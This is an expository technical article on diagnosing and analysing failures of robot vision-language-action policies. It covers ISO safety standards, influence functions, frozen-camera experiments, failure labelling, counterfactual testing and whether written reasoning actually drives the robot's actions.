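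The joint state is a more likely source of shortcuts. When demonstrations are similar, the arm's posture may predict its next movement without camera input. Suh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reliance on the joint state suppressed visual learning or limited generalization to new positions, though only under particular training and observation settings.

Requirements on data can prevent a shortcut only if somebody has thought of the cue. In Hawkins's example, images must cover every combination of rain, fog and glare. This would keep a detector from associating stop signs with dry weather, but not from associating them with hedges, which the requirement does not mention.

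### Root causes in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 21448 with a causal model of how insufficiencies arise in AI elements. According to its central clause, quoted in *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), an *AI triggering condition* activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which causes an *AI error*, and one component's error can propagate through the AI system. Developers must identify these errors, faults and insufficiencies in their safety analysis.

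The model adds a layer of root causes behind the insufficiency. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), a webinar for developers, groups them into problems with data (such as the collection strategy), problems with design (such as how training optimizes the model's parameters), and insufficient requirements. Burton earlier proposed a similar model, in which limitations of the training data or the architecture cause an insufficiency in the trained model. His model also includes a post-processing step, such as a plausibility check, so an erroneous output leads to an unsafe action only if this step fails to compensate for it.

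In the basket example, the triggering condition is that somebody has moved the basket. The functional insufficiency is the policy's tendency to go to a fixed position, and the AI error is an action chunk that leads to the empty spot. The root cause is that the demonstrations never varied the basket's position, because nobody wrote a data requirement for it. The gap in the data is thus a cause of the insufficiency, which is a property of the trained policy.

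Developers also have to analyze their datasets for insufficiencies, identify the root causes, and assess whether the insufficiencies could violate a safety requirement. In Hawkins's example, the developers have about 52,000 images from German roads for a car that will drive in the United Kingdom. They remove signs that British roads do not have, and they add synthetic images because heavy rain is too rare in the originals. They would still need images of British signs that Germany lacks. An analysis like this can find a gap before training, but only by comparing the dataset with a written requirement.

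Working backward from a failure to its cause is much harder. Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this on a VLA model for driving, using 1,996 real driving clips. They disturbed the images in seven ways, such as fog, motion blur and excess brightness, so they knew the cause of each disturbance. A learned diagnosis of the cause from signals further downstream was right about 30% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common cause.

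Priyadershi and colleagues also fitted a structural causal model, a graph whose arrows lead from causes to effects. It contained a path to a deviation in the car's trajectory for only three of the seven disturbances, whereas a direct comparison of clean and disturbed clips found an effect for all seven. Finding no path in such a graph is therefore weak evidence that a condition is harmless. They still argue that a causal graph is the right type of evidence for hazard identification, because a ranked list of influential features doesn't show what causes what. They concede that this depends on their reading of the standard, in which cause-and-effect analysis requires evidence about what would happen if the cause were changed.

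ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning without going into specific methods such as deep neural networks. It is provisional, and ISO lists it for revision. A successor on definitions and concepts, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), entered the work program on 7 October 2026, so the vocabulary may still change.

### Tracing a failure to demonstrations

If the data are the suspected cause, the engineer will want to know which demonstrations are responsible. *Influence functions* estimate this without retraining the network once for every demonstration. They calculate how the trained weights, and with them the behavior, would shift if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. For a demonstration z and any quantity f that depends on the trained weights θ:

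influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the loss on demonstration z. It gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest. The minus sign reverses this direction because giving z more weight makes training reduce the loss on z. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the overall training loss and describes how sharply that loss rises as the weights change in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the shift in directions where the rise is sharp. ∇f(θ) converts the shift in the weights into a change in f. A positive result means that giving z more weight would increase f.

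For an image classifier, f can be the loss on a single misclassified image. A robot's success depends on a whole rollout, including what happens when the gripper touches the mug, and nobody can differentiate a real table and mug. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, get around this with a result from reinforcement learning. They choose f to be J, the average score of the policy's rollouts, whose gradient can be estimated from the rollouts themselves:

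∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

R(τ) is the score of rollout τ, for example based on whether it succeeded or failed. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action aₜ it took in situation sₜ, and E is the average over rollouts. With this gradient in the influence formula, a demonstration ranks high if it made the actions in successful rollouts more probable, and low if it made those in failed rollouts more probable.

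Agia and colleagues used the ranking to filter out harmful demonstrations and select useful new ones. On RoboMimic, a simulated manipulation benchmark, less than 33% of the data was enough to train state-of-the-art diffusion policies, which, like flow matching, generate actions from noise. In experiments on physical robots, the method produced similar gains, isolated spurious correlations in the data, and improved the later training of a generalist policy.

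These results are good evidence that the ranking finds demonstrations that matter for success on average, but weaker evidence for a claim about one particular failure. The score applies to the whole rollout, so it penalizes a good early movement along with a later mistake, and only averaging over many rollouts separates the two. The formula also describes a very small change in weighting, whereas deleting two thirds of the data is a large one. For a model the size of π0.5, H would have more than three billion rows, so any practical method has to approximate it. Retraining without the suspect demonstrations is a more direct test.

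Even an accurate ranking of demonstrations does not show which feature in them misled the policy. If the basket never moved, every demonstration supports the shortcut about equally, so none stands out. A ranking also cannot include situations that nobody recorded, such as the upside-down mug.

### When the camera freezes

Training data usually contain no examples of camera failures. Suppose a communication failure makes a robot's camera keep sending the same old image while the arm continues to move. The communication failure is a fault, so it is outside the scope of ISO 21448. But ISO also notes that a scene can include the failure of parts of the system. An analyst can therefore treat the frozen image as a condition of the scene and ask whether the policy's response to it reveals a functional insufficiency.

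A black image shows the overlap between the standards more clearly. It may come from a defective camera or from a worker's hand in front of a working one. The policy receives much the same input in both cases, but only the defect is a fault.

Suh and colleagues compared the effects of blacking out one camera and freezing it at its last image in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, measuring both success and physical effects. The following results are for π0.5 with the joint state as an input and a wrist camera that failed at the start. Each condition had 150 simulated rollouts.

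| | Normal image | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Moved another object more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Sustained contact force above 100 N | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Both conditions look like severe failures when judged only by task success, but the frozen image caused far more dangerous movement. However, π0.5 dropped the object more often with a black image (4.0% of rollouts) than with a frozen one (2.0%) when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed.

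The harm from a frozen image develops over time. During the first 20 steps, or one second, the arm's commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have with a working wrist camera. Between steps 50 and 79, the two directions were practically unrelated. These policies receive only one image per camera at a time, and an old image looks like any other, so nothing in it shows that it is outdated. The joint state could reveal the problem by showing that the arm has moved since the image was taken. But adding the joint state raised success with a frozen scene camera by only 1.4 percentage points in π0.5 and 6.6 in GR00T N1.7.

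If the robot is not required to detect outdated images, its continued movement points to an insufficiency of specification. Checking the images' timestamps outside the network might be enough to correct it. If the developer did assign detection to the policy, the policy has a performance insufficiency. The cause could be the design, which gives the policy a single image per camera, or a lack of outdated images in training.

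An experiment with π0.5 suggests that the training data are partly responsible. Suh and colleagues trained the model with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the samples. Its success rate rose from 2.7% to 53.0% with a frozen scene camera, and from 0.0% to 30.0% with a frozen wrist camera, although the training included no frozen images. The physical effects were mixed. In a version without the joint state, training with a blacked-out wrist camera made excessive joint speeds less frequent when that camera froze, but the share of steps in which the robot touched something other than its target rose from 5.91% to 9.98%.

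On a real robot arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in nine of ten trials when the scene camera's image was black, but in two of those nine it touched something it should not have. It succeeded in five of ten trials when the scene camera's image was frozen, and in none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. A robot that halted as soon as a camera failed would have scored zero in all four conditions. The written requirements must specify whether the robot should halt or try to finish the task, because neither the demonstrations nor the training loss can determine this.

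## Sorting failures by observing the robot and changing its inputs

Once a robot has written requirements, an engineer can check its behavior against them without examining the network's internals. A company that buys a policy may have no other choice, because the seller may withhold the weights. The engineer can still record rollouts and rerun the robot under altered conditions.

### Labels for the apparent stage

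The simplest method is to watch failed rollouts and label each with the stage where it seems to have gone wrong. Two research groups did this for π0.5 and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested π0.5 and three other policies on the SO-101, a cheap tabletop arm with imprecise motors and some play in its joints. Each policy had 20 trials at each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by color, packing snacks into a box, and inserting a pen into a holder. π0.5 succeeded most often, in 45 of its 80 trials. Yu and Qiu labeled 45.7% of its failures "state mismatch", which they count as a semantic problem, and this was the lowest share of the four policies. They labeled 91.4% of its failures as involving unstable grasps and the same share as involving loops of repeated movements, both of which they count as execution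 problems. They conclude that π0.5 is comparatively strong on semantics and weak in control.

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 two tasks in a single instruction, on a different arm. One instruction, for example, was to put a red tea bag into a box, close the box, and then place a pepper on a blue plate. π0.5 failed in all 20 trials, and Xu and colleagues classified every failure as language-related and none as physical. In 12 trials it made an error about the task, such as carrying out the wrong one or switching at the wrong time, and in the other eight it made an error about the target within a task.

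The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues first checked that π0.5 could do each task separately in at least 80% of trials, and they used only objects from its training data. Combining the tasks in one instruction was the main new difficulty, so one would expect most failures to involve language. Yu and Qiu used short, single-task instructions on an arm that makes precise grasping hard.

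In another *APT* experiment, the main type of failure changed within one benchmark. Xu and colleagues tested π0.5 on simulated pick-and-place tasks, scoring separately whether it followed the instruction and whether it completed the task. With familiar objects, it followed 98% of instructions and completed 84% of tasks. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it followed 62% and completed 50%. If every completed task also counts as a followed instruction, 14 of the 16 percentage points of failure with familiar objects were failures of execution. In unfamiliar conditions, 38 of the 50 points were failures to follow the instruction. Whether a policy is judged "weak in execution" therefore depends on the tests as well as the policy.

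The labeling schemes also differ. Xu and colleagues put each trial into exactly one category. Yu and Qiu describe assigning one primary label per failure, but their counts for π0.5 total 85 labels for 35 failures. In the packing task, each of the nine failures is labeled as an unstable grasp, a repetition and a state mismatch. State mismatch includes trying to transport an object after failing to grasp it, so one failed grasp can count as both an execution failure and a semantic one.

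When a rollout contains several errors, a rule for choosing among them makes the labels more consistent. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a mobile robot in which a planner selects subtasks and a VLA model executes them. It labels each of 81 failed rollouts by the earliest error that the robot never recovered from and that prevented completion. For example, if the robot never grasps an object but later tries to place it, the failure is labeled as a grasping failure. Under this rule, 21.0% of failures were due to task planning, 25.9% to navigation and base positioning, and 53.1% to manipulation. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of 30 sampled cases. *In-Context VLA* (2026) uses a similar rule to divide failures among perception, grounding and control.

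Wang and colleagues then added aids for each stage, such as a check on whether the target is within reach from the base's position, without changing the VLA model. Success rose from 19% to 47%. The labels evidently identified stages where help was useful, but help at one stage can compensate for a defect at another. For example, moving the base closer would also help a VLA model that had only learned to grasp from one distance.

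Reviewers can agree on a wrong label, because they all apply the same rule to the same evidence. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) used an AI model to diagnose 18 failures of a navigation agent from text logs, and then to check the diagnoses against the camera images. The check changed the category of two failures and refined the explanation of the mechanism in the other 16. *HumanCLAW* (2026) replaces human judgment with a program that goes through an ordered list of rules and assigns the label from the first rule that matches the log. Anyone can reproduce these labels exactly, but reordering the rules could change them.

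Some labels also require a guess about what the robot was trying to do. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, define an execution failure as failing to carry out an intended subgoal, and a planning failure as pursuing an inappropriate target, subgoal or order. If a gripper closes between a cloth and a basket, an observer may be unable to tell which it was reaching for. *WorldFailBench* includes a category for indeterminate failures and warns that mistaking an execution problem for a planning problem can direct improvements at the wrong component. The model's description of what it sees would help but may not be enough, because, as *VLAN* (2026) cautions, a model that names an obstacle correctly and then acts wrongly may still have misjudged where the obstacle is.

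### Changing one input at a time

A label describes what happened in one rollout. To find out what the behavior depends on, an experimenter can rerun the policy and change only one input. Because π0.5 generates its actions from random noise, the experimenter has to use the same noise in both runs or repeat each condition often enough to average over it. These comparisons can expose shortcut learning, and *VLA-Trace* (2026) makes them by masking images and editing prompts.

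*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the method to π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and Being-H0.5. Its benchmark, BeTTER, rearranges scenes and instructions but requires only movements that the policy was trained on, so an unfamiliar movement cannot be the reason the robot fails.

In one simulated task, the instruction identifies an object either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by color ("red" or "blue"). GR00T N1.6 grasped the correct object in every trial when the instruction gave the position. When the instruction gave the color and the objects had swapped places, it grasped the correct object in only 5% of trials for each color. A policy that ignored the instruction would have been right about half the time on average, so GR00T N1.6 was responding to the color word. In training, "red" had always been paired with a downward movement, and the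 policy apparently learned to move down in response to the word.

Another task tested whether policies can recombine familiar steps. The demonstrations showed a burger being packed first, followed by either fries or a drink. π0.5 succeeded in 60% of trials with burger then fries and 45% with burger then drink. When instructed to pack fries and then a drink, it succeeded in only 5% of trials, and it typically failed by starting with the burger.

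The experimenters also tested π0.5, the model that Yu and Qiu used, on a real SO-101 arm. They trained it on 100 demonstrations with a lemon and a mangosteen, then told it to put all the fruits into a basket, varying each fruit's starting position. They published the typical behavior in each condition but not the number of trials.

| | Mangosteen on table | Mangosteen in basket | No mangosteen |
|---|---|---|---|
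| Lemon on table | Packs both | Packs lemon, then stops | Packs lemon, then grasps at empty air |
| Lemon in basket | Often freezes | Stays still | Moves back and forth or grasps at air |
| No lemon | Packs mangosteen | Stays still | Grasps at air |

With only the lemon on the table, the arm packed it, moved to where the mangosteen usually lay, and closed its gripper on nothing. The instruction still made sense, since the lemon was the only fruit there. The arm also made the second reach when the mangosteen was present, so the reach does not require seeing the mangosteen. Someone who watched only the rollout without the mangosteen might have labeled the failure an unstable grasp. Comparing the two cases shows that the policy continued a memorized motion without the visual cue for it.

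The paper attributes this to overreliance on the joint state, but the comparison does not establish that cause. After the first step, the camera also showed a lemon in the basket, as it did in the demonstrations before the reach for the mangosteen. The image could equally have triggered the second reach. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change either the joint state or the image while holding the other fixed.

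The cause of the freezing is also hard to identify. The arm often froze when the lemon was already in the basket and the mangosteen was on the table, yet it packed the mangosteen when there was no lemon. It started from the same resting posture in both cases, so the joint state alone cannot be the cause. The paper proposes a conflict between the image, in which the task looks half finished, and the posture, which matches the start of the task. This would explain both results, but again nobody tested it by varying the posture.

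*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* traces such failures to small backbones and low image resolution. The supporting tests used another model, InternVL-3.5, which answered questions about images and did not control a robot. Its score on a benchmark for locating objects fell from 29.5 to 7.5 when it received a single small image instead of several detailed patches. Low resolution may well harm VLA models too, but these tests cannot show that it caused π0.5's failures.

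A change in the input affects every computation that follows. Even in a well-controlled comparison, an experimenter can therefore attribute the change in behavior to the mangosteen, but not to the image encoder or the action expert.

### Correcting one output at a time

If a system has readable intermediate outputs, an experimenter can intervene between its stages. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CanTest, a method for testing agents that follow written directions through a simulated building. A language model writes the directions. CanTest varies them to find more failures, then attributes each failure to one of four capabilities.

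CanTest begins by checking the output of every capability at every step against an oracle, a procedure that supplies the expected output:

- For perception, the oracle compares the agent's object labels and boxes with those of an image-annotation model.
- For memory, it compares the agent's description of what it has passed with a record of what was visible along the way.
- For planning, it compares the planned route with that of an expert program that has the complete map. The error is 1 minus a similarity score that allows for differences in pace.
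- For decisions, it compares the chosen action with the action in the agent's previous plan.

Many of the errors that the oracles find are harmless. CanTest therefore takes each error, a pair (C, t) of a capability and a time step, and replaces the faulty output with the oracle's. Everything before step t stays as it was, and the agent continues from there. The indicator δ records whether the correction would have saved the run:

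δ(C, t) = 1 if the original run fails and the corrected run succeeds, otherwise 0

CanTest attributes a failure to the earliest error whose correction would make the agent succeed (the smallest t with δ = 1). Suppose an agent overlooks a painting at step 5, mistakes a green door for a cupboard at step 12, and plans a route past the door at step 13. Correcting the first error doesn't change the outcome, but correcting either of the later two gets the agent to its destination. CanTest would attribute this failure to the perception error at step 12.

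Chen and colleagues tested three navigation agents and checked the oracles by using the oracles' outputs to repair the failures. The repairs worked in 81.3% to 96.7% of cases, depending on the agent and the capability. These rates are below 100% even though the attribution already requires that a correction lead to success. Chen and colleagues say the rates are lower for perception, memory and planning because early errors spread, and variation between runs may also contribute.

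The counterfactual test is much stronger evidence than a label, but it can mislead in two ways. First, the planning oracle has a complete map, so its route may let an agent succeed even when the agent's real weakness is elsewhere. The earliest-error rule corrects for this only if the oracles also detect the earlier weakness. Second, a failure can have two causes, each sufficient by itself. If an agent misreads two doors and either mistake makes it miss its destination, correcting only one never produces a success, so no error has δ = 1 and the rule can't select a cause.

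CanTest requires the experimenter to read and replace the output of each capability, restart the run from any step, and obtain correct outputs from an expert. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transferring the oracles to the physical world is difficult. MoSAFE's experimenters had similar access to a working driving system, but they deleted detections to introduce errors, whereas CanTest removes errors.

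A policy that outputs only action chunks gives the experimenter no intermediate outputs to correct, but part of the method still applies. In a simulator, an experimenter can return to step t of a failed rollout, replace one action chunk with an expert's, and let the policy continue. If the robot now succeeds, the original chunk contributed to the failure. Repeating this for every chunk shows when the decisive error occurred, which helps if a failed placement results from a poor grasp several seconds earlier. But the test doesn't identify which capability failed, because replacing the chunk corrects the action whether the encoder missed an object or the backbone misread a word.

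### Two policies with the same test record

Suppose two policies receive the instruction "Put the spoon in the box. Put the pepper on the plate." Both put the spoon in the box and stop. In policy A, the backbone loses everything after the first full stop, so the action expert receives no information about the pepper. In policy B, the backbone represents both sentences correctly, but every demonstration ended once an object was in the box, so the action expert learned to stop there.

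An engineer runs controlled comparisons. Replacing the pepper with a carrot in the second sentence does not change what either policy does. Replacing the spoon with a fork in the first sentence makes both pack the fork. If the engineer gives the instructions one at a time, both policies carry them out. Under Xu and colleagues' scheme, an observer would probably call both failures language-related, although policy B has no defect in how it handles language.

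Any method that uses only the recorded inputs and actions from these tests, however careful, must give the same diagnosis for both policies, because their records are the same. If that diagnosis is a single internal defect, it is wrong for at least one of them.

A new instruction, "Put the spoon in the box and the pepper on the plate", can separate the two policies. Policy A receives the whole instruction before the full stop and completes both tasks, while policy B still stops after the spoon. However, the engineer will only think of this test after suspecting that punctuation matters. The result also doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a policy that loses track of any instruction longer than a certain number of words.

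Fixing policy A's defect requires a backbone that processes several sentences, while fixing policy B's requires demonstrations that continue after the box.

### Task failure and hazardous behavior

All these methods start from rollouts in which the robot failed at its task, but a SOTIF analysis starts from hazardous behavior. An arm can fail without endangering anything, for example by freezing above an empty table, and it can also knock over a bottle while completing its task.

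SafeStage, the benchmark of risk scenarios, measures how much the two sets differ. Luo and colleagues ran four policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, in simulation. With ordinary instructions, the policies completed the task in 33.7% of rollouts, and 70.8% of these successes violated a safety condition. In one scenario, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on the can. A policy that simply moves the can counts as successful even though the bottle falls, so an analyst who sorted only the failed rollouts would miss this case.

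Luo and colleagues built every scenario to have a direct but unsafe solution, so the 70.8% figure is not an estimate for an ordinary kitchen. Their automatic checks seem reliable. In 240 rollouts that humans also judged, the checks found 98.8% of the violations, and 95.8% of the violations they reported were real.

A low violation rate can also be misleading. GR00T N1.7 had the lowest rate in scenarios where the hazard arises after the task is completed, such as an object left too close to the edge of a shelf. But it completed only 10.6% of tasks overall, and Luo and colleagues suggest that it may seldom have got far enough to leave anything unsafe.

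They also made a controlled comparison by changing only the instruction so that it described the specific hazard, for example that the can supports a bottle and must stay in place until the robot has moved the bottle. This reduced the share of rollouts that were both successful and safe from 9.8% to 5.9%. In scenarios where the hazard is present from the start, the violation rate barely changed, from 91.8% to 90.8%, so adding the warning was not enough to prevent the violations. The policies may have failed to extract the warning from the text, or they may have extracted it but failed to turn it into a different sequence of movements.

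## Policies that output a plan or description before they act

The policies in Luo and colleagues' experiment output only movements. Other policies first output something people can read, such as a subtask in words or a path across the camera image. An engineer can then check the plan separately from the movement that follows.

### What the action stage receives

The simplest readable output is a subtask in words. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 system, a reasoning model plans the task and gives a VLA model a natural-language instruction for each step. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the VLA model uses its own vision to carry out the step, so it receives the camera images as well as the instruction. It can also write smaller steps for itself. In an example from the technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the model has the goal of sorting clothes and writes the thought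 "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes".

DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters, writes a longer piece of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the instruction "turn on the stove". The policy describes the scene, notes where the stove and its knob are, and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove." It then generates ten actions from the images, the instruction and this text, and writes new text before the next ten.

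Such text can include object positions, but DeepThinkVLA gives only rough ones, such as "right-middle" for the stove. GraspVLA, a grasping policy from 2025, instead outputs numerical values for a box around the target in the image, then for a gripper pose. Its action expert takes these as input along with the backbone's activations for the images.

Fast-ThinkAct (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026), developed at NVIDIA, predicts a path of five waypoints, the points in the image through which the gripper should pass. Its action model receives the network's internal states for these waypoints and, separately, its own observation of the scene.

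*ThinkingVLA* (2026) presents a policy that predicts future images, interleaved with written reasoning, and derives its actions by inverse dynamics, which means working out which action leads from one state to the next. The action stage therefore needs both the current view and the predicted one.

In each of these systems, information about the scene can reach the action stage without passing through the readable output. The action stage needs this information because a description such as "right-middle" doesn't locate a knob precisely enough to grasp it. But this second route also means that a policy can output a correct plan and then take actions that don't follow it.

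### Gemini Robotics 2.5

DeepMind's newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026, keeps the division between reasoning and action. Parada (2026) introduces it as a vision-language-action model. Blanco's (2026) article about the launch explains that it controls the arms and hands, while a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, follows the workflow over several steps and adapts to changing conditions.

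The previous generation had the same arrangement. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) described it as one in which the reasoning model observes the room, works out the steps, coordinates with the VLA model and tracks progress until the task is done. DeepMind also tests the reasoning model separately. The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures, for example, whether the model can predict that a task is impossible and whether it asks for human help when uncertain.

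If the reasoning model in the new system still passes on instructions in words, an engineer could log them and check each one against the scene. Blanco points out that the reported results leave out how the two models communicate and how long each takes to respond. Humanoid robots picked and sorted parts on a Mercedes-Benz production line with a 96% success rate, but this figure covers both models together, so it doesn't show which model caused the 4% failure rate.

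### A wrong subtask and a badly executed one

Suppose a policy writes subtasks as it attempts Luo and colleagues' task with the bottle on the coffee can. In one rollout, it writes "pick up the can" and lifts the can smoothly, and the bottle falls. In another, it writes "move the bottle to the table", but the gripper closes too early and knocks the bottle over. Both rollouts end with a fallen bottle, so the final scene alone would not distinguish them.

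The analyst can check the written subtask against a requirement, such as never moving an object that supports another. "Pick up the can" violates this requirement because a bottle is standing on the can. The planning stage therefore has an output insufficiency, as when a road sign is labeled "vehicle", and the bottle on the can is the triggering condition. The action stage did what the subtask required. In the second rollout, the subtask is right but the action chunk is inadequate, so the insufficiency lies after the plan. The developer could address the first failure with training examples of stacked objects and the second with better demonstrations of grasping bottles.

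The analyst can also rerun the first rollout with a corrected subtask, much as Chen and colleagues corrected the outputs of navigation agents. If the arm now puts the bottle safely on the table, the wrong subtask contributed to the fall. If the arm still lifts the can, the subtask had little influence, and the error in it is not enough reason to blame the planning stage.

*Do What You Say* (2025) found that most task failures of the reasoning policy it examined happened because the action stage failed to execute the plan. It calls the misalignment between a written plan and the physical outcome the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". This gap includes cases where the arm ignores a plan to move a bottle and cases where it attempts the move but fumbles. The gap can therefore be wide even when the plan strongly influences the action.

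### Whether the action depends on the plan

The main objection to using a written plan in a safety analysis is that the action may not depend on it. In *faithful* reasoning, as Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use the term, the text reflects the process that produces the action. They contrast it with *functional* reasoning, which improves performance and may or may not be faithful. Their strictest definition of faithfulness involves overwriting one step of the reasoning:

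p(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, z₁ … zₖ₋₁) = E[ p(a | z_K) ]

Here a is the action, o is the observation, and z₁ to z_K are the reasoning steps. The left side is the distribution of actions after an experimenter replaces step k with z′. The right side is an average over the later steps that follow from z′, and it does not include the observation. The equation therefore holds only if the observation can affect the action only through step k. For example, if someone changes "keep the lane" to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn even though the image still suggests going straight.

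Few robot arms could meet this standard, because the action stage needs the image to position the gripper. But to locate an error, the analyst only has to know that changing the relevant statement, such as the one naming the object to pick up, changes the action accordingly.

Reading a policy's stated reasoning is not enough to establish that the reasoning influenced the action. Foutter and colleagues show that consistency between scene, reasoning and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a policy can write a plausible explanation and compute the action by another route. For 200 samples, they also had an annotator compare a driving model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The planned trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. This gives reason to doubt that the reasoning determines the trajectory, but only an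 intervention on the text can establish whether it does.

Trinh and colleagues intervened in this way on DeepThinkVLA, using LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks that share one scene, so that only language identifies the goal. A program replaced every object name in the instruction, the reasoning or both with the name of another object. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". To combine a wrong instruction with correct reasoning, they had the policy write its reasoning from the original instruction and the current image, then inserted that text before every set of ten actions. Each condition had 600 rollouts.

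| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Reference |
| Correct | Wrong | 20.8 |
| Wrong | Correct | 38.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 85.8 |

Correct reasoning restored 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to a wrong instruction, and success rose in all ten tasks. If the reasoning had only repeated what the image already determined, inserting it would have changed nothing. Success still fell 38.0 points short of the reference, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points, so the action stage evidently also draws on the instruction directly. Losing both the instruction and the reasoning lowers success by far more than the sum of the drops from losing each alone, which suggests that each can partly substitute for the other.

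The experiment makes the reasoning matter more in one respect, because the tasks share a scene and the image doesn't show the policy which one to do. Corrupting the reasoning did less harm in the other LIBERO suites, where the image or the fixed goal reveals more about the task. Many of the substituted names also referred to objects that were not on the table, so the policy often had only one feasible task to choose.

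Trinh and colleagues cite two earlier results that suggest the same thing. When experimenters gave GraspVLA the reasoning for one task and the instruction for another, it completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.20% of trials and never completed the instructed one. In the work that introduced written reasoning for robot policies, rewriting the reasoning after human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

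Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, obtained a very different result with DeepThinkVLA. They trained a second model to predict whether partly written reasoning would turn out correct, and used it to steer the choice of the next words. This raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. Yet task success remained largely unchanged across 1,509 rollouts on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with altered textures, lighting and distracting objects. In one example, the policy wrote that it had grasped the cream cheese while still approaching it, and correcting the text made little difference to the action chunk.

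The same method did change the behavior of Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA model for driving. Correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the collision rate fell by 30.4% on the 300 hardest of 888 simulated clips. In one scene, the model had planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although its left-turn arrow was yellow. After Karnik and colleagues corrected the reasoning, the model planned to stop, and the best of six planned trajectories deviated from the reference by an average of 2.02 meters instead of 8.83.

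The two findings about DeepThinkVLA are compatible if its actions depend on some kinds of statement but not others. Karnik and colleagues cite evidence that its actions are sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. The wrist camera may already show whether the gripper is holding something, but no image in LIBERO-Goal shows which task the user wants done. A wrong object name in DeepThinkVLA's text is therefore a plausible cause of a wrong grasp, while a wrong statement about the gripper is weak evidence of any other fault. An analyst would have to test each type of statement before relying on it, and repeat the tests for a different policy.

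Experimenters can also remove reasoning instead of altering it. *Fast ECoT* (2025) forced a policy to act after only the first i of its N reasoning steps and compared this action, Aᵢ, with the action A that followed the complete reasoning:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The result is the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions. A large value indicates that the omitted steps affected the action. When the policy wrote no reasoning at all, the action hardly changed. The paper's likely explanation is that the policy was adapted from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning and may have kept its direct route from image to action. With Gemini Robotics 1.5, by contrast, turning on written thoughts considerably improved progress on tasks with several steps. This shows that the reasoning helps the policy perform the task, but not that each written thought explains the movement that follows.

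### What Fast-ThinkAct's text describes

Fast-ThinkAct can produce a text description, but it does not use that text to act. Earlier reasoning policies write about 250 tokens per decision, whereas Fast-ThinkAct generates six latent vectors (lists of numbers that do not correspond to words) and then five tokens for the waypoints. A small language model, the verbalizer, can translate the vectors into a description, such as an arm moving over the table and gripping a glass.

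The verbalizer learns from a larger teacher model that writes its reasoning out. For each training example, the teacher produces several versions, and a reward ranks them. The training loss compares the best version, τ⁺, with the worst, τ⁻:

L = −E[ log σ( β · ( log p(τ⁺|z)/p₀(τ⁺) − log p(τ⁻|z)/p₀(τ⁻) ) ) ]

In this formula, p(τ|z) is the probability that the verbalizer assigns to a text τ given the latent vectors z, and p₀(τ) is the probability without them. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the latent vectors raise the probability of the better text relative to the worse one. It has no term for whether the text matches the movement the robot then makes.

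When the robot is working, the action model takes as input its own observation and the stored internal states of the waypoint tokens. It does not use the verbalizer's text, and developers can leave the verbalizer out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer can produce plausible but inaccurate descriptions, and add that this does not affect the robot's actions. That independence makes faults harder for a safety analyst to locate. If the text mentions a glass and the arm reaches for a bottle, the latent vectors may have represented the wrong object, or the verbalizer may have mistranslated them.

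The text and the movement share a source, because the waypoint tokens come after the latent vectors and can draw on them. The text may often describe the plan correctly for this reason. But the waypoint tokens can also draw on the image and the instruction, so the movement may depend on information that the verbalizer doesn't receive.

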